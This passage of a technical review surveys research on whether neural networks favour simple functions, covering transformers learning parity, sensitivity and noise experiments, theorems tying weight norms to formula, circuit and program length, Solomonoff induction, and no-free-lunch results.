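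Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute the parity, majority, first bit or mean of strings of 4 to 30 bits. They measured sharpness, or how much a small random change to the parameters alters the output. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other three functions. In transformers learning the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

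They then connected fragility to generalisation. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by a random function, and recorded how each network labelled the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original random functions, especially when the training set was small. New transformers trained on all 1,024 labels of a completed function also reached flatter solutions than transformers trained on all the original labels.

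The theorem is not about program length. Hahn and Rofin prove that a simple program computes parity at every input length even in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Other researchers had already built a transformer for parity by hand but could not reach it by training, so a short description in the network's own operations was not enough for training to find the solution.

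Parity becomes easy if the transformer can write down intermediate results, first the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each result depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays small however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness even for strings of around 300 bits. The short program for parity is this same loop, but the training data have to include its steps.

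The theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long inputs, not the course of training. It covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the decoders used in most language models behave the same way.

### Noisy parities in 2026

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a small transformer decoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the fully connected network used in the earlier experiments. The task was to learn the parity of a hidden half of *d* input bits. Raising *d* makes the task harder, and Paren could add noise by mislabelling a chosen share of the training data.

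Without noise, the MLP reliably learned tasks of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and of up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer behaved differently, and the table gives its training and test accuracies in per cent. The fixed budget was 10,000 training steps, while the scaled budget grew with the training set so that training used each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | 18 bits, fixed budget: training | 18 bits, fixed budget: test | 18 bits, scaled budget: training | 18 bits, scaled budget: test | 22 bits, scaled budget: training | 22 bits, scaled budget: test |
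|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 | 82.2 | 50.6 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 | 90.4 | 59.7 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 60.0 |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 70.2 |

Under the fixed budget, the transformer fitted nearly all of 2,400 examples but learned the wrong function, and with 80,000 examples it could not fit the training set. The failure with 80,000 examples cannot come from a preference among functions that fit the data, since the network never found one. More examples rule out more wrong functions, so an ideal posterior sampler should do better with them. Paren therefore attributes this failure to slow optimisation. In any parity experiment, poor test accuracy shows a network's preference only if its training accuracy is high.

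When the labels were noisy, the MLP often memorised the wrong ones, while the transformer tended to learn the underlying parity. Larger training sets widened this difference. The MLP still handled long inputs better than the transformer did.

Paren also trained the networks on inputs that each contained five short parities of two, four or six bits, which each matched the label 60% of the time, and one longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the reliable parity once it had ten or more bits. With an endless supply of new examples, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse. It could no longer memorise examples, so it often learned almost nothing.

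The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It was trained with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The MLP had neither, and both could help a network resist noisy labels. Paren presents the results as a contrast between two typical set-ups.

One of Paren's results is evidence that smoothness doesn't fully explain which functions training tends to produce. Both networks learned the 16-bit task perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Flipping any of the eight bits the target depends on changes its output, so its average sensitivity is 8, the same as that of a random function of 16 bits. A much smoother function also fits the data. It returns 1 on the roughly 4,000 training inputs with that label and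 0 everywhere else, and its average sensitivity is just under 2. Both networks instead learned the target, which is about four times as sensitive but has a far shorter program. The transformers that learned sparse parity from 30,000 strings of 40 bits also learned the more sensitive function, although memorising the examples would have given an average sensitivity close to zero.

### When the smoother answer is wrong

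Paren's noise affected the labels. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead computed the labels from clean inputs, then flipped some of the input bits. They asked whether a network trained on such data learns the original function well enough to label clean inputs.

This kind of noise can change the best prediction. Suppose the label is the AND of two bits and each bit flips with 30% probability. Even when both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both original bits were 1 is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the best prediction from the noisy bits is always 0. Peters and colleagues proved that, for random functions of many bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is on average smoother than the original function. With 30% noise, its average sensitivity is about 0.24*n*, compared with 0.5*n* for the original.

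Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are exceptions because each is its own best predictor. Transformers did well on sparse versions of both. On three sparse majority tasks with 2,000 examples and modest noise, the median transformer of 300 beat the best of 300 LSTMs.

Results were very different for 3,200 random functions that each depended on between five and eight input bits. The transformers predicted labels from noisy inputs almost as well as possible, but mostly failed on clean ones, and did worst when the best noisy predictor was much smoother than the original function. In those cases the smoother function usually also fitted the noisy data better, so any good learner would have chosen it, and the result alone does not show a preference for smoothness.

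Peters and colleagues therefore built a "trap": a function whose best noisy predictor is much smoother but only slightly more accurate on noisy data. Transformers converged on the smoother function. LSTMs failed too, but by memorising the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the original function, though only if the strength of the reward was in a narrow range. (Their abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula in the paper rewards it, as the argument requires.)

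The trap experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that trained transformers favour smooth functions, because the data barely distinguished the two candidate functions and changing the reward for sensitivity changed the outcome. However, it involves only one constructed function, and Peters and colleagues compared the candidates' sensitivity, not the length of their programs.

### How far parity can carry the argument

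Defenders of a broader notion of simplicity can reply that parity is unusual. Bhattamishra and colleagues computed four complexity measures for 200,000 random networks with seven input bits, and sensitivity correlated strongly with the other three, including the size of the shortest formula. Paren also expects definitions of simplicity to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. Many real tasks are also smooth. The verdict of a film review often depends on a few words, so changing a random word rarely changes the answer. If the measures agree on the functions that matter in practice, it makes little difference which one describes a network's bias.

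The correlations are real, but they come from functions that random networks produce. Hardly any of these are like parity, so the sample can't show which property the networks respond to. Mingard's thesis gives another example where the measures disagree, a truth table that repeats 01001. It compresses well but has a long DNF, because its period of five doesn't divide the powers of two that the input bits represent.

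Another reply is that what counts as simple depends on the architecture. A machine with only two states can compute parity by reading one bit at a time, and an LSTM resembles such a machine. Joar Skalse wrote in the 2020 discussion of his post that a neural network normally cannot properly "see" certain functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, such as recognising palindromes. He suggested that much research on new architectures consists of enabling networks to "see" more functions, for example with units designed for arithmetic. Another participant proposed that a plain feed-forward network might be unable to "see" any algorithm that repeats the same procedure many times.

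Mingard's thesis makes the similar point that each architecture has its own ranking of functions, just as each universal computer has its own version of Kolmogorov complexity. But the versions for any two universal computers differ by at most a constant, whereas De Palma and colleagues showed that the penalty wide random ReLU networks place on parity grows with the number of inputs. A network of fixed depth is not a universal computer, so a short program is not guaranteed to have a short equivalent in its weights.

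Smoothness does not fully describe the bias either. Copying a string of bits is smooth, since flipping one input bit changes only one output bit, but according to Skalse, a fully connected network does not learn it as a general rule.

With enough input bits, sensitivity also fails to rank functions correctly in the prior. A few hundred parameters are enough to specify the parity of 20 bits in the small ReLU network from the earlier guess-and-check example, so the network computes it with a probability of at least 2^(−2,640). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^2,640 of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions can be that likely. Almost all the others have an average sensitivity close to 10, half that of parity. Parity is therefore far more probable in this network than nearly every smoother function.

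## The case that simple means a short program, 2025 to 2026

Parity of 20 bits is more probable in that small ReLU network than nearly every smoother function because a few hundred parameters are enough to specify it. This suggests ranking functions by the length of their shortest description in terms of the network's own parts. Three recent theorems do this using the weight norm, which measures the total size of a network's weights. The smallest norm a network needs to compute a function tracks the length of the function's shortest description. That description is a formula for a two-layer network, a circuit for a deep network, and a program for a network that applies the same layers repeatedly.

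Parity shows how much DNFs, circuits and programs can differ in size. A DNF needs a separate AND for each of half the possible inputs. A circuit can reuse intermediate results, so it can chain "exclusive or" operations, which take four gates each. A program can loop over the bits, so its length doesn't grow with the number of bits.

| Description | Parity of 7 bits | Parity of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
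| DNF (input bits in the formula) | 448 | 10,485,760 |
| Circuit (AND, OR and NOT gates) | 24 | 76 |
| Program | A line or two | The same line or two |

The weight norm matters in practice because most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a small norm means a short description, weight decay pushes training towards short descriptions.

### Formulas in a two-layer network

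Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, analysed the simplest case, the network with weights of −1, 0 or 1 that never learned the parity of seven bits. Each hidden unit computes an AND, in which a weight of 1 includes an input bit, −1 includes its negation, and 0 leaves the bit out. The output is the OR of the hidden units, so each setting of the weights defines a DNF formula whose length is the number of non-zero weights. The smallest norm of any weights that compute a function is therefore the length of the function's shortest DNF.

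According to Mingard's thesis, which includes this work, the prior exponentially favours functions with short DNFs. These functions are more probable because a short formula leaves the rest of the network relatively free to vary. In the network with four inputs and eight hidden units, parity takes up all eight units, so its probability is only about 2 × 10^(−11). To copy the first bit, only one unit has to encode that bit alone. The other seven can encode any AND that includes the bit, since such an AND is true only when the first bit is 1. A third of all possible ANDs include it, so the probability of copying the first bit is at least 4 × 10^(−5), nearly two million times that of parity.

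Weight decay adds a further preference for short formulas during training, and Mingard reports that it significantly improved generalisation.

However, short formulas also tend to be smooth. When an AND of three bits outputs 1, flipping any other input bit leaves the output unchanged. The theorem describes exactly what this network favours, but that preference is compatible with the evidence for smoothness and is much narrower than a preference for short programs in general.

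### Circuits in deep networks

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, allows any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The networks in this case are residual networks of any depth and width with ReLU units, and they compute functions of real numbers. A circuit works with binary digits and can only approximate such a function, so Jacot considers C(*f*, ε), the number of gates needed for an error of at most ε. The theory classifies functions by how fast this number grows:

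C(*f*, ε) ≤ *c* ε^(−γ)

With γ = 3, for example, halving the error takes up to eight times as many gates.

For networks, Jacot uses a norm that gives more importance to weights with a stronger effect on the output. A rough calculation links this norm to circuit size. Let R be the sum, over all weights, of the weight's size times the rate at which the output changes with it. Suppose we keep connections at random, with probabilities proportional to their share of R, then delete the others and scale up the rest to compensate. If N connections remain, the typical error is about R/√N, so about R²/ε² connections are enough for an error of ε, however large the original network. The number of gates per connection grows only logarithmically with the precision, so a small circuit can approximate any network with a small norm. The full proof needs a more complicated norm than R. In the other direction,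 Jacot combines a series of increasingly precise circuits into a single residual network with a limited norm.

Turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising the norm might yield a circuit with a million gates when a thousand would be enough.

The norm also limits how abruptly the output can change with the input. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is trivial to compute but violates this limit. Jacot describes the norm as a mixture of computability and regularity, which have little to do with each other in high dimensions. The theorem thus combines the two readings of "simple" and is not evidence for one over the other.

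Whether training can find small circuits is a separate question. No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit that fits given data does much better than trying them all. Jacot is optimistic because the problem becomes nearly convex when γ is above 2, and in a convex problem descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models. Above the threshold, if several functions each need a circuit of a given size, their average needs one at most a constant factor larger, no matter how many functions are averaged. The proof adapts multilevel Monte Carlo, which estimates an average from rough versions of many terms, which take little computation, and precise versions of a few, which take more.

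However, this convexity applies to functions, while training adjusts parameters. Jacot leaves to future work a proof that gradient descent finds even an approximately smallest circuit. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, add that it is not yet clear whether practical optimisers minimise this norm.

### Programs in looped networks

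A program can repeat an instruction a million times, while a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. A network with a fixed number of layers has the same limitation, since it takes the same number of successive steps on every input. According to Jacot, small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs mainly when the program's running time far exceeds its length.

Looping removes this limitation. A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, and its memory grows by one position at each step, so it can continue for as long as the task requires. Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering loop in a similar way, because each new token becomes part of the next input.

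Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates the norm of such a network to program length. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ, up to a fixed maximum. Without this condition, the digits of a single weight could hold an entire program. To get the norm in units of δ, raise the size of each weight to a power *p* (2 for ordinary weight decay), add up the results and divide by δ^*p*. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, this simply counts the non-zero weights. Let N(*f*) be its smallest value among all looped transformers that compute *f*. The theorem is

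N(*f*) ~ K(*f*)/log2 K(*f*)

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(*f*) grows.

The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights. Units with no non-zero incoming weights have no effect, so the program can leave them out, and at most about N units remain. The program lists the non-zero weights row by row. Each weight takes about log2 N bits for its column and a constant number of bits for everything else. General instructions for running a transformer add a fixed length. The function therefore has a program of about N log2 N bits, which is an upper bound on K(*f*). It follows that N must be at least about K(*f*)/log2 K(*f*).

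The list is also a compressed file, so it gives an error bound of the same kind as the compression bounds for language models. If the network fits all *m* training examples, the leading term of the bound is N log2 N/*m*. With 1,000 non-zero weights and 100,000 examples, this term is 10%.

The second half turns a program of *n* bits into a network. Musat stores the program in the pattern of which weights are non-zero, because storing one bit in each weight could take up to *n* non-zero weights, which is too many. The pattern occupies a grid of *b* rows and *b* columns, with *b* about *n*/(log2 *n*)². Musat makes the number of non-zero weights, *k*, large enough that there are at least 2^*n* ways to place them in the grid's *b*² positions, one for each program of *n* bits. As *n* grows, *k* approaches *n*/log2 *n*, so each non-zero weight contributes about log2 *n* bits through its position.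 A small circuit reads the grid into the network's memory one entry at a time. Another part of the network, of fixed size, simulates a universal computer that runs the program.

Convergence to the limit is very slow. For a program of about a million bits (2^20), the formula gives 52,000 non-zero weights, but the grid in Musat's construction would contain about 387,000.

Still, the theorem gives a much stronger link to Kolmogorov complexity than the simplicity bias bound, which only shows that complex functions are improbable. The theorem shows that every function with a short program, however sensitive to its input, can be computed by a network with a correspondingly small norm. For example, one small looped network computes parity for strings of every length.

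### From the best network to the whole prior

Musat uses the theorem to compare two learners. The first minimises K(*f*) plus the number of bits needed to encode the training data given *f*, which amounts to picking the most probable function under the universal prior. The second minimises the usual training loss plus λ times N(*f*), as ideal training with weight decay would. As tasks become more complex, the ratio of the total description length given by the second learner's function to the best possible length approaches 1. This requires λ to be close to log2 of the best length, which is about 20 for a description of a million bits. No general procedure can compute that length, so in practice one would have to find a good λ by trial and error.

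Two descriptions whose lengths have a ratio close to 1 can still differ by many bits. A description 1% longer than a million bits has 10,000 extra bits, which lowers that solution's posterior probability under the universal prior by a factor of 2^10,000. The two learners can therefore choose different functions that make different predictions.

A more serious limit, which Musat states, is that the link to the universal prior holds only for the best solution. A Bayesian learner's predictions depend on the whole distribution of parameter settings that fit the data. Musat thinks the posterior under an ordinary weight prior, such as a normal distribution, is unlikely to resemble the posterior under the universal prior.

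The evidence for this comes from drawing each weight independently in larger and larger networks. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output, whatever the input, because a few non-zero weights scattered across a huge network almost never connect into a working computation.

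Making probability fall exponentially with the norm N(*f*) doesn't give a valid prior either, because the probabilities would sum to infinity. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, but the probability of each would fall only as fast as β^(−K/log2 K) for some constant β. As in the chaotic tanh networks, the total depends on how the number of functions grows relative to how their probabilities fall, and here the number always grows faster.

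Musat calls these negative results partial, leaving open whether networks with large norms could still give a sensible prior over programs. Musat also leaves open all questions about the course of training.

Ebtekar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the volume of parameter space. Buzaglo and colleagues found a bias towards the functions of narrow networks. These networks can encode small circuits, which are related to short programs but not the same. Whether the bias extends to all short programs, and what this would mean for practical training, "remain to be seen".

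They also warn that simplicity, measured by description length, depends on the description language. One can read any prior as a preference for simplicity by inventing a language in which probable outcomes have short descriptions. A two-layer network favours functions that are simple in the language of DNFs, where parity of 20 bits is very complicated. The claim that networks prefer short programs is much stronger, because the length of a function's shortest program differs between universal languages by at most a constant.

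Researchers can also try to train such a prior into a network. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a network that learned to approximate Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian prediction with the universal prior, by training on the output of random programs with limited running time. They add that the training data alone cannot explain the network's success on new inputs, since many other functions would have fitted the same data. They therefore want researchers to look for a nearly universal bias in architectures before training.

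### Averaging over programs and over parameters

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives the same kind of guarantee for Solomonoff induction and for Bayesian learning on a network. The derivation treats every string of T bits as a program and gives each the same prior probability. It needs no explicit preference for short programs. If 100 bits are enough for some computation, the computer never reads the rest, so 2^(T−100) strings perform that computation. Together they have a prior probability of 2^(−100).

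The learner predicts each label by averaging over all programs, weighted by how well they have predicted the earlier labels. Its total log loss in bits is −log2 of the average probability that the programs gave to the whole sequence of labels. If a program has prior weight 2^(−C), this average is at least 2^(−C) times the probability that program gave to the sequence. The learner's total loss is therefore at most C bits more than the program's, however long the sequence is.

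Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because some programs never stop, so Bushnaq limits each program's time and memory. The argument still holds for every program that stays within the limits, so the learner does almost as well as the best efficient predictor. Switching to another universal computer adds a fixed number of bits to C, multiplies the memory by a constant and increases the time from *t* to about *t* log *t*.

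The last step replaces strings with parameter settings drawn uniformly from a box. Choose any setting *w** as a reference. Let V be the share of the box in which the network's log2 probabilities are within ε of those of *w** for every possible input. After N examples,

total loss ≤ loss of *w** + log2(1/V) + Nε

For example, if V is 2^(−1000), ε is 0.001 and N is a million, the learner's expected loss is at most 2,000 bits more than that of *w**, or 0.002 bits per example.

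Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, this guarantee holds even if the kind of input changes over time. If a learner sees photos of animals outdoors and then indoors, its total loss on both still cannot be much worse than that of *w**. We would hope for such a guarantee from a learner that extracts general rules. But the settings counted in V have to agree with *w** on all possible inputs, not just on average over the training data, which may make V much smaller.

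The guarantee does not show that networks favour short programs, because its last step would apply equally to the parameters of other models, such as the coefficients of a polynomial. Showing that averaging over parameters is equivalent to averaging over programs needs two more statements, which Bushnaq offers as conjectures. The first is that averaging over programs predicts nearly as well as averaging over a network's parameters. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a program can simulate a network. The second is the reverse, that averaging over a network's parameters predicts nearly as well as averaging over programs. This would require a program of C bits to take up a fraction of at least about 2^(−C) of the parameter space, apart from a fixed overhead for building a simulated computer.

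Under the second conjecture, every function with a short program would occupy a reasonable share of parameter space. Ordinary input-output maps lack such a lower bound. Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because many cannot simulate a universal computer. Transformers that write intermediate steps can, but Bushnaq could not prove the conjecture even for them.

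The difficulty is with the parameters that a short program doesn't need. A computer never reads the unused part of a string, but in a network every parameter can affect the result. The unneeded parameters add to the program's share of the volume only to the extent that they can vary without interfering. In the two-layer network above, each spare unit could take only a third of its possible settings, a loss of about 1.6 bits per unit. Bushnaq's attempts at a proof all ended with a factor greater than 1 in front of C. If the factor were 3, the proof would guarantee a 100-bit program only 2^(−300) of the space.

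Musat's negative results do not refute the conjecture. When every parameter comes from a continuous range, practically all weights are non-zero, and Musat left a very similar case open.

### Short programs that local search misses

These guarantees apply to Bayesian learning, and the weight-norm theorems apply to the best possible solution. Critics of the comparison with Solomonoff induction object that gradient descent neither performs Bayesian learning nor finds the best possible solution. It starts at a random point and takes small steps, so it finds a short program only if a path of gradual improvements leads there. The critics compare this to evolution, which also searches locally and has rarely produced wheels, even though wheels are a simple idea.

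Their standard example is a hidden parity, in which each label is the "exclusive or" of an unknown subset of 40 input bits. There are about 1.1 trillion subsets, but linear algebra finds the right one at once. Each labelled string gives one equation modulo 2, with 40 unknowns that record whether each bit belongs to the subset. Fifty random strings determine the answer with probability above 99.9%. A learner with the universal prior would also need few examples, because 40 bits and some fixed instructions specify the function.

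Gradient descent struggles because a nearly correct subset predicts the labels no better than a random guess. A candidate with 39 of the 40 memberships right agrees with the labels on exactly half of all strings. Networks do learn hidden parities of moderate size, but they need far more data than linear algebra does. In Paren's experiments, a fully connected network reliably learned the parity of 11 out of 22 bits from 80,000 examples. Linear algebra would almost always need no more than 32.

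One defence of the comparison is that training finds short programs in stages when the early stages already reduce the loss. Parity, for example, becomes easy for a transformer if the training data include the running result after each bit. On this account, training favours only those short programs that have useful intermediate versions, and a prior over functions cannot determine which programs those are, however close it is to the universal prior.

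### Programs found inside networks

The program-synthesis hypothesis holds that deep learning in effect searches for compact programs. Furman's evidence for it comes from trained networks rather than from priors. Furman uses "program" to mean a computation built from small pieces, each depending on only a few inputs, with later pieces combining the results of earlier ones.

Furman's clearest example is grokking in a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113 from around 30% of all pairs of numbers. By the time it generalises to the other pairs, the network represents each number as an angle on several circles and adds the angles for *a* and *b* using trigonometric identities. It then scores each possible answer *c* by adding up

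cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for several whole numbers *k*. For the correct answer every cosine equals 1, while for a wrong answer the cosines tend to cancel. Researchers located each of these steps in the weights and checked them by disabling parts of the network.

The other main example is a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. A unit that responds to dog heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Car detectors combine detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The network also reuses simple parts, such as edge detectors, for many kinds of object.

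These examples show that training can produce compact algorithms, but not that it usually does. Furman acknowledges that such clear results are very rare, and argues that current methods may miss most of the structure. That might be so, but structure nobody has found is not evidence for the hypothesis. In the modular addition example, Furman attributes the switch from memorised answers to the algorithm to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This fits well with the theorems that link small norms to short descriptions, but it is weaker evidence about the parameter-function map, because engineers add the penalty to training.

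Furman describes two remaining gaps in the hypothesis. First, nobody has defined which program a network implements. Because the weights can vary continuously, one can move smoothly from a network with one algorithm to a network with another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. Second, it is unclear how gradient descent could search for programs efficiently when even the fastest known approximations of Solomonoff induction take exponential time.

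A reader of the essay objected that generalisation depends only on a network's outputs, so the claim should be about simple functions, not programs. Furman agreed that the claim is ultimately about the learned function, but replied that one cannot judge simplicity without looking at implementations. K(*f*) is defined over every program that computes *f*, whereas gradient descent has access only to the current weights and their immediate surroundings. Two networks with identical outputs on every input can therefore change differently at the next training step.

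Furman therefore distinguishes three levels: the parameters, the effective program and the function. Networks with the same architecture all have the same number of parameters, but in some of them many units are inactive or redundant, so the effective program is much smaller. This is a good argument about training. It also shows a limitation of the sampling experiments, which record only the function.

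### One function, two mechanisms

In the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues, a function is a list of 128 outputs. Two networks can compute the parity of seven bits by different mechanisms. One adds up the bits and checks whether the sum is odd. The other has 64 hidden units, each of which is active for a different input with an odd number of 1s. Their 128 outputs are identical, so P(*f*) includes the parameter settings for both mechanisms. Even an exact value of P(*f*) would not show how much of it comes from the general rule and how much from the 64 special cases.

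Program length doesn't help much at this size either, because a general rule is hardly shorter than the table of outputs. With 20 input bits, the table grows to about a million bits, while the rule doesn't get any longer.

Longer inputs can therefore provide evidence that 128 inputs cannot. If a network trained on strings of up to 20 bits also answers correctly on 100-bit strings, it must have learned something more general than a stored answer for each short string. A plain feed-forward network takes inputs of a fixed length, so this test requires a recurrent network or a transformer. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned a different general rule that matches the target on short strings.

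Storage limits allow a similar test at a fixed length. A network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each can hold at most 80,000 bits. If it computes parity correctly for all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, it cannot have stored the answers one by one. It could still rely on many partial regularities rather than a single rule.

Evidence from inside the network is more direct. A network that computes parity with a loop has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Researchers could look for this information in the state of a recurrent network and reverse it partway through a string. If the network uses the loop, its final answer should change for every string, wherever in the string they make the reversal. A network that recognises whole strings would have no single piece of information with this effect.

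One could also delete the weights that have no effect and count how many remain, as in the first half of Musat's proof. If a looped network has learned a general rule, the count should stay about the same as the training strings get longer. It should grow if the network has instead learned separate special cases, and for parity it could then double with each additional bit.

Researchers could apply these tests to random networks to see how a function's probability is divided between mechanisms. They would run guess and check on a very small network, keep the samples that compute the target on every input, and test each one for the general rule. The share that passes would measure how strongly the parameter-function map favours the rule over special cases with the same outputs.

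## Whether a preference for simplicity explains good prediction, 2023 to 2026

Neural networks' preference for simple functions helps them predict only if the functions people want them to learn are simple in the same way. Mathematics alone cannot guarantee that they are. A result from the 1990s shows that, averaged over all possible targets, a preference for simple functions predicts no better than a preference for complicated ones.

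### No preference helps on average

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems for learning from labelled examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short version. If a target function is drawn uniformly at random from all the functions that assign one of *k* labels to each input, and a learner sees the correct labels for some of the inputs, its expected error on the remaining inputs is (*k* − 1)/*k*, or one half for two labels. This holds for any learning rule, because the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the others.

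There are only sixteen functions of two bits, few enough to check by hand. Four of them fit a training set in which the inputs 00 and 01 both give 0. One learner picks the simplest of the four, which always returns 0, while a contrarian learner picks the one that returns 1 only for the input 10.

| True function | Output for 10 | Output for 11 | Mistakes of the simple learner | Mistakes of the contrarian |
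|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 only for 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

Both learners average one mistake on the two unseen inputs. A learner that chose either of the other two functions would also average one mistake. The same is true for any other labels of 00 and 01.

The tie depends on giving all four targets equal weight. Suppose that "always 0" is the true function half the time, "copy the first bit" a quarter of the time, and each of the other two an eighth of the time. The simple learner then makes 0.75 mistakes on average, while the contrarian still makes 1.

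Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that nobody has given a good reason for weighting all possible targets equally, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker claim that every learning algorithm has a bias that suits some targets and not others.

Lattimore and Hutter replaced the equal weights with Solomonoff's universal prior and proved that some learner then beats chance. They call the result "extremely weak" because the guaranteed advantage may be tiny. They also show that a preference for simplicity can fail on a simple target if the training inputs are badly chosen. For example, suppose the target copies the first of four bits and the training set contains only the eight inputs that start with 0. The simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on every other input. The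 simple learner's two mistakes in the table have the same cause. Choosing the training inputs at random usually prevents such mistakes.

### Compressible data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the no free lunch theorems hardly matter in practice, because real data are far more compressible than typical data and neural networks are also biased towards low complexity.

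They start with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Anyone who has a classifier that predicts labels well can use it to compress them, by giving short codes to the labels it considers likely. Random labels almost never compress, so a classifier can fit them well only if its own description is about as long as the list of labels. For *n* random labels in C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *p* has

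average loss ≥ ln C − (ln 2/*n*)(K(*p*) + 2 log2 K(*p*) + log2(1/δ) + *c*)

where *c* is a small constant. With a million random labels in two classes and a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the loss is at least about 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

Real datasets are not random in this way. A standard compression program reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the same data took up 837 megabytes when it was randomly shuffled before compression. Goldblum and colleagues also used trained networks to compress the labels of tables and images, usually to well below the length of a plain list of them.

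However, showing that labels are not random is not enough to explain good prediction, because data and networks can both favour low complexity without favouring the same functions. For example, a line or two of code can generate the parity labels of all 20-bit strings, but networks biased towards smooth functions do badly on parity.

The evidence about networks comes from three kinds of experiment. In one, Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into small images with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a compression bound accounted for most of its performance. Its bias is evidently useful well beyond photographs. But it may not be the best bias for tables, where ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees in experiments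 by Teney and colleagues.

Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences as the shortest formulas for them grew longer. Larger versions of the model assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences. But GPT-3 had already learned from a vast amount of text, so these results are only weak evidence about the parameter-function map.

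The third experiment did include untrained networks. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each of several GPT-2 models, and measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The average was 98.36 for coin tosses and 98.00 for the smallest untrained model, a tiny difference, though too large to be chance with so many samples. After training, the average was 60.81 for the smallest model and 46.34 for the largest. The measure detects only repetition, so it may miss other regularities in the untrained models' output. Still, nearly all of the measured preference for simplicity came from training on text, which weakens the case that the architecture matches the data before training.

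Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no one can prove mathematically what real datasets are like. Joar Skalse said in an online discussion that mathematics also cannot establish his assumption that real problems follow a distribution similar to the universal prior. That assumption connects low Kolmogorov complexity to low test error. He also said that the prior of neural networks is only mostly correlated with Kolmogorov complexity, and only for typical problems.

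### A flexible model with a soft preference

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the puzzle of overparameterised networks needs no new theory. On this view, a learner flexible enough to fit anything can still predict well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions, which makes complex solutions less likely without excluding them.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of *x* from *x*⁰ up to *x*¹⁵⁰. Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty

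sum over *j* of 2^*j* *w*_*j*²

where *w*_*j* is the weight of *x*^*j*. The penalty doubles with each power, so the fit uses high powers only when the data require them. If the points lie on a line, the result is close to a line. If they are pure noise, the polynomial still passes through them. A model with 151 weights thus behaves much as the networks in the random-label experiment did. In another test, a 15th-order polynomial with a similar penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, for three different targets and training sets of 10 to 100 points.

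Goldblum and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers, averaging the outputs of a small network (GoogLeNet) and a large one (ViT-B/16) with a penalty on the large network's share. The small network scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on ImageNet, while the large one scored 72.0% and 81.1%. The combination matched the better network on both, with 93.9% and 81.1%, but fell about three points short of the small one on CIFAR-100.

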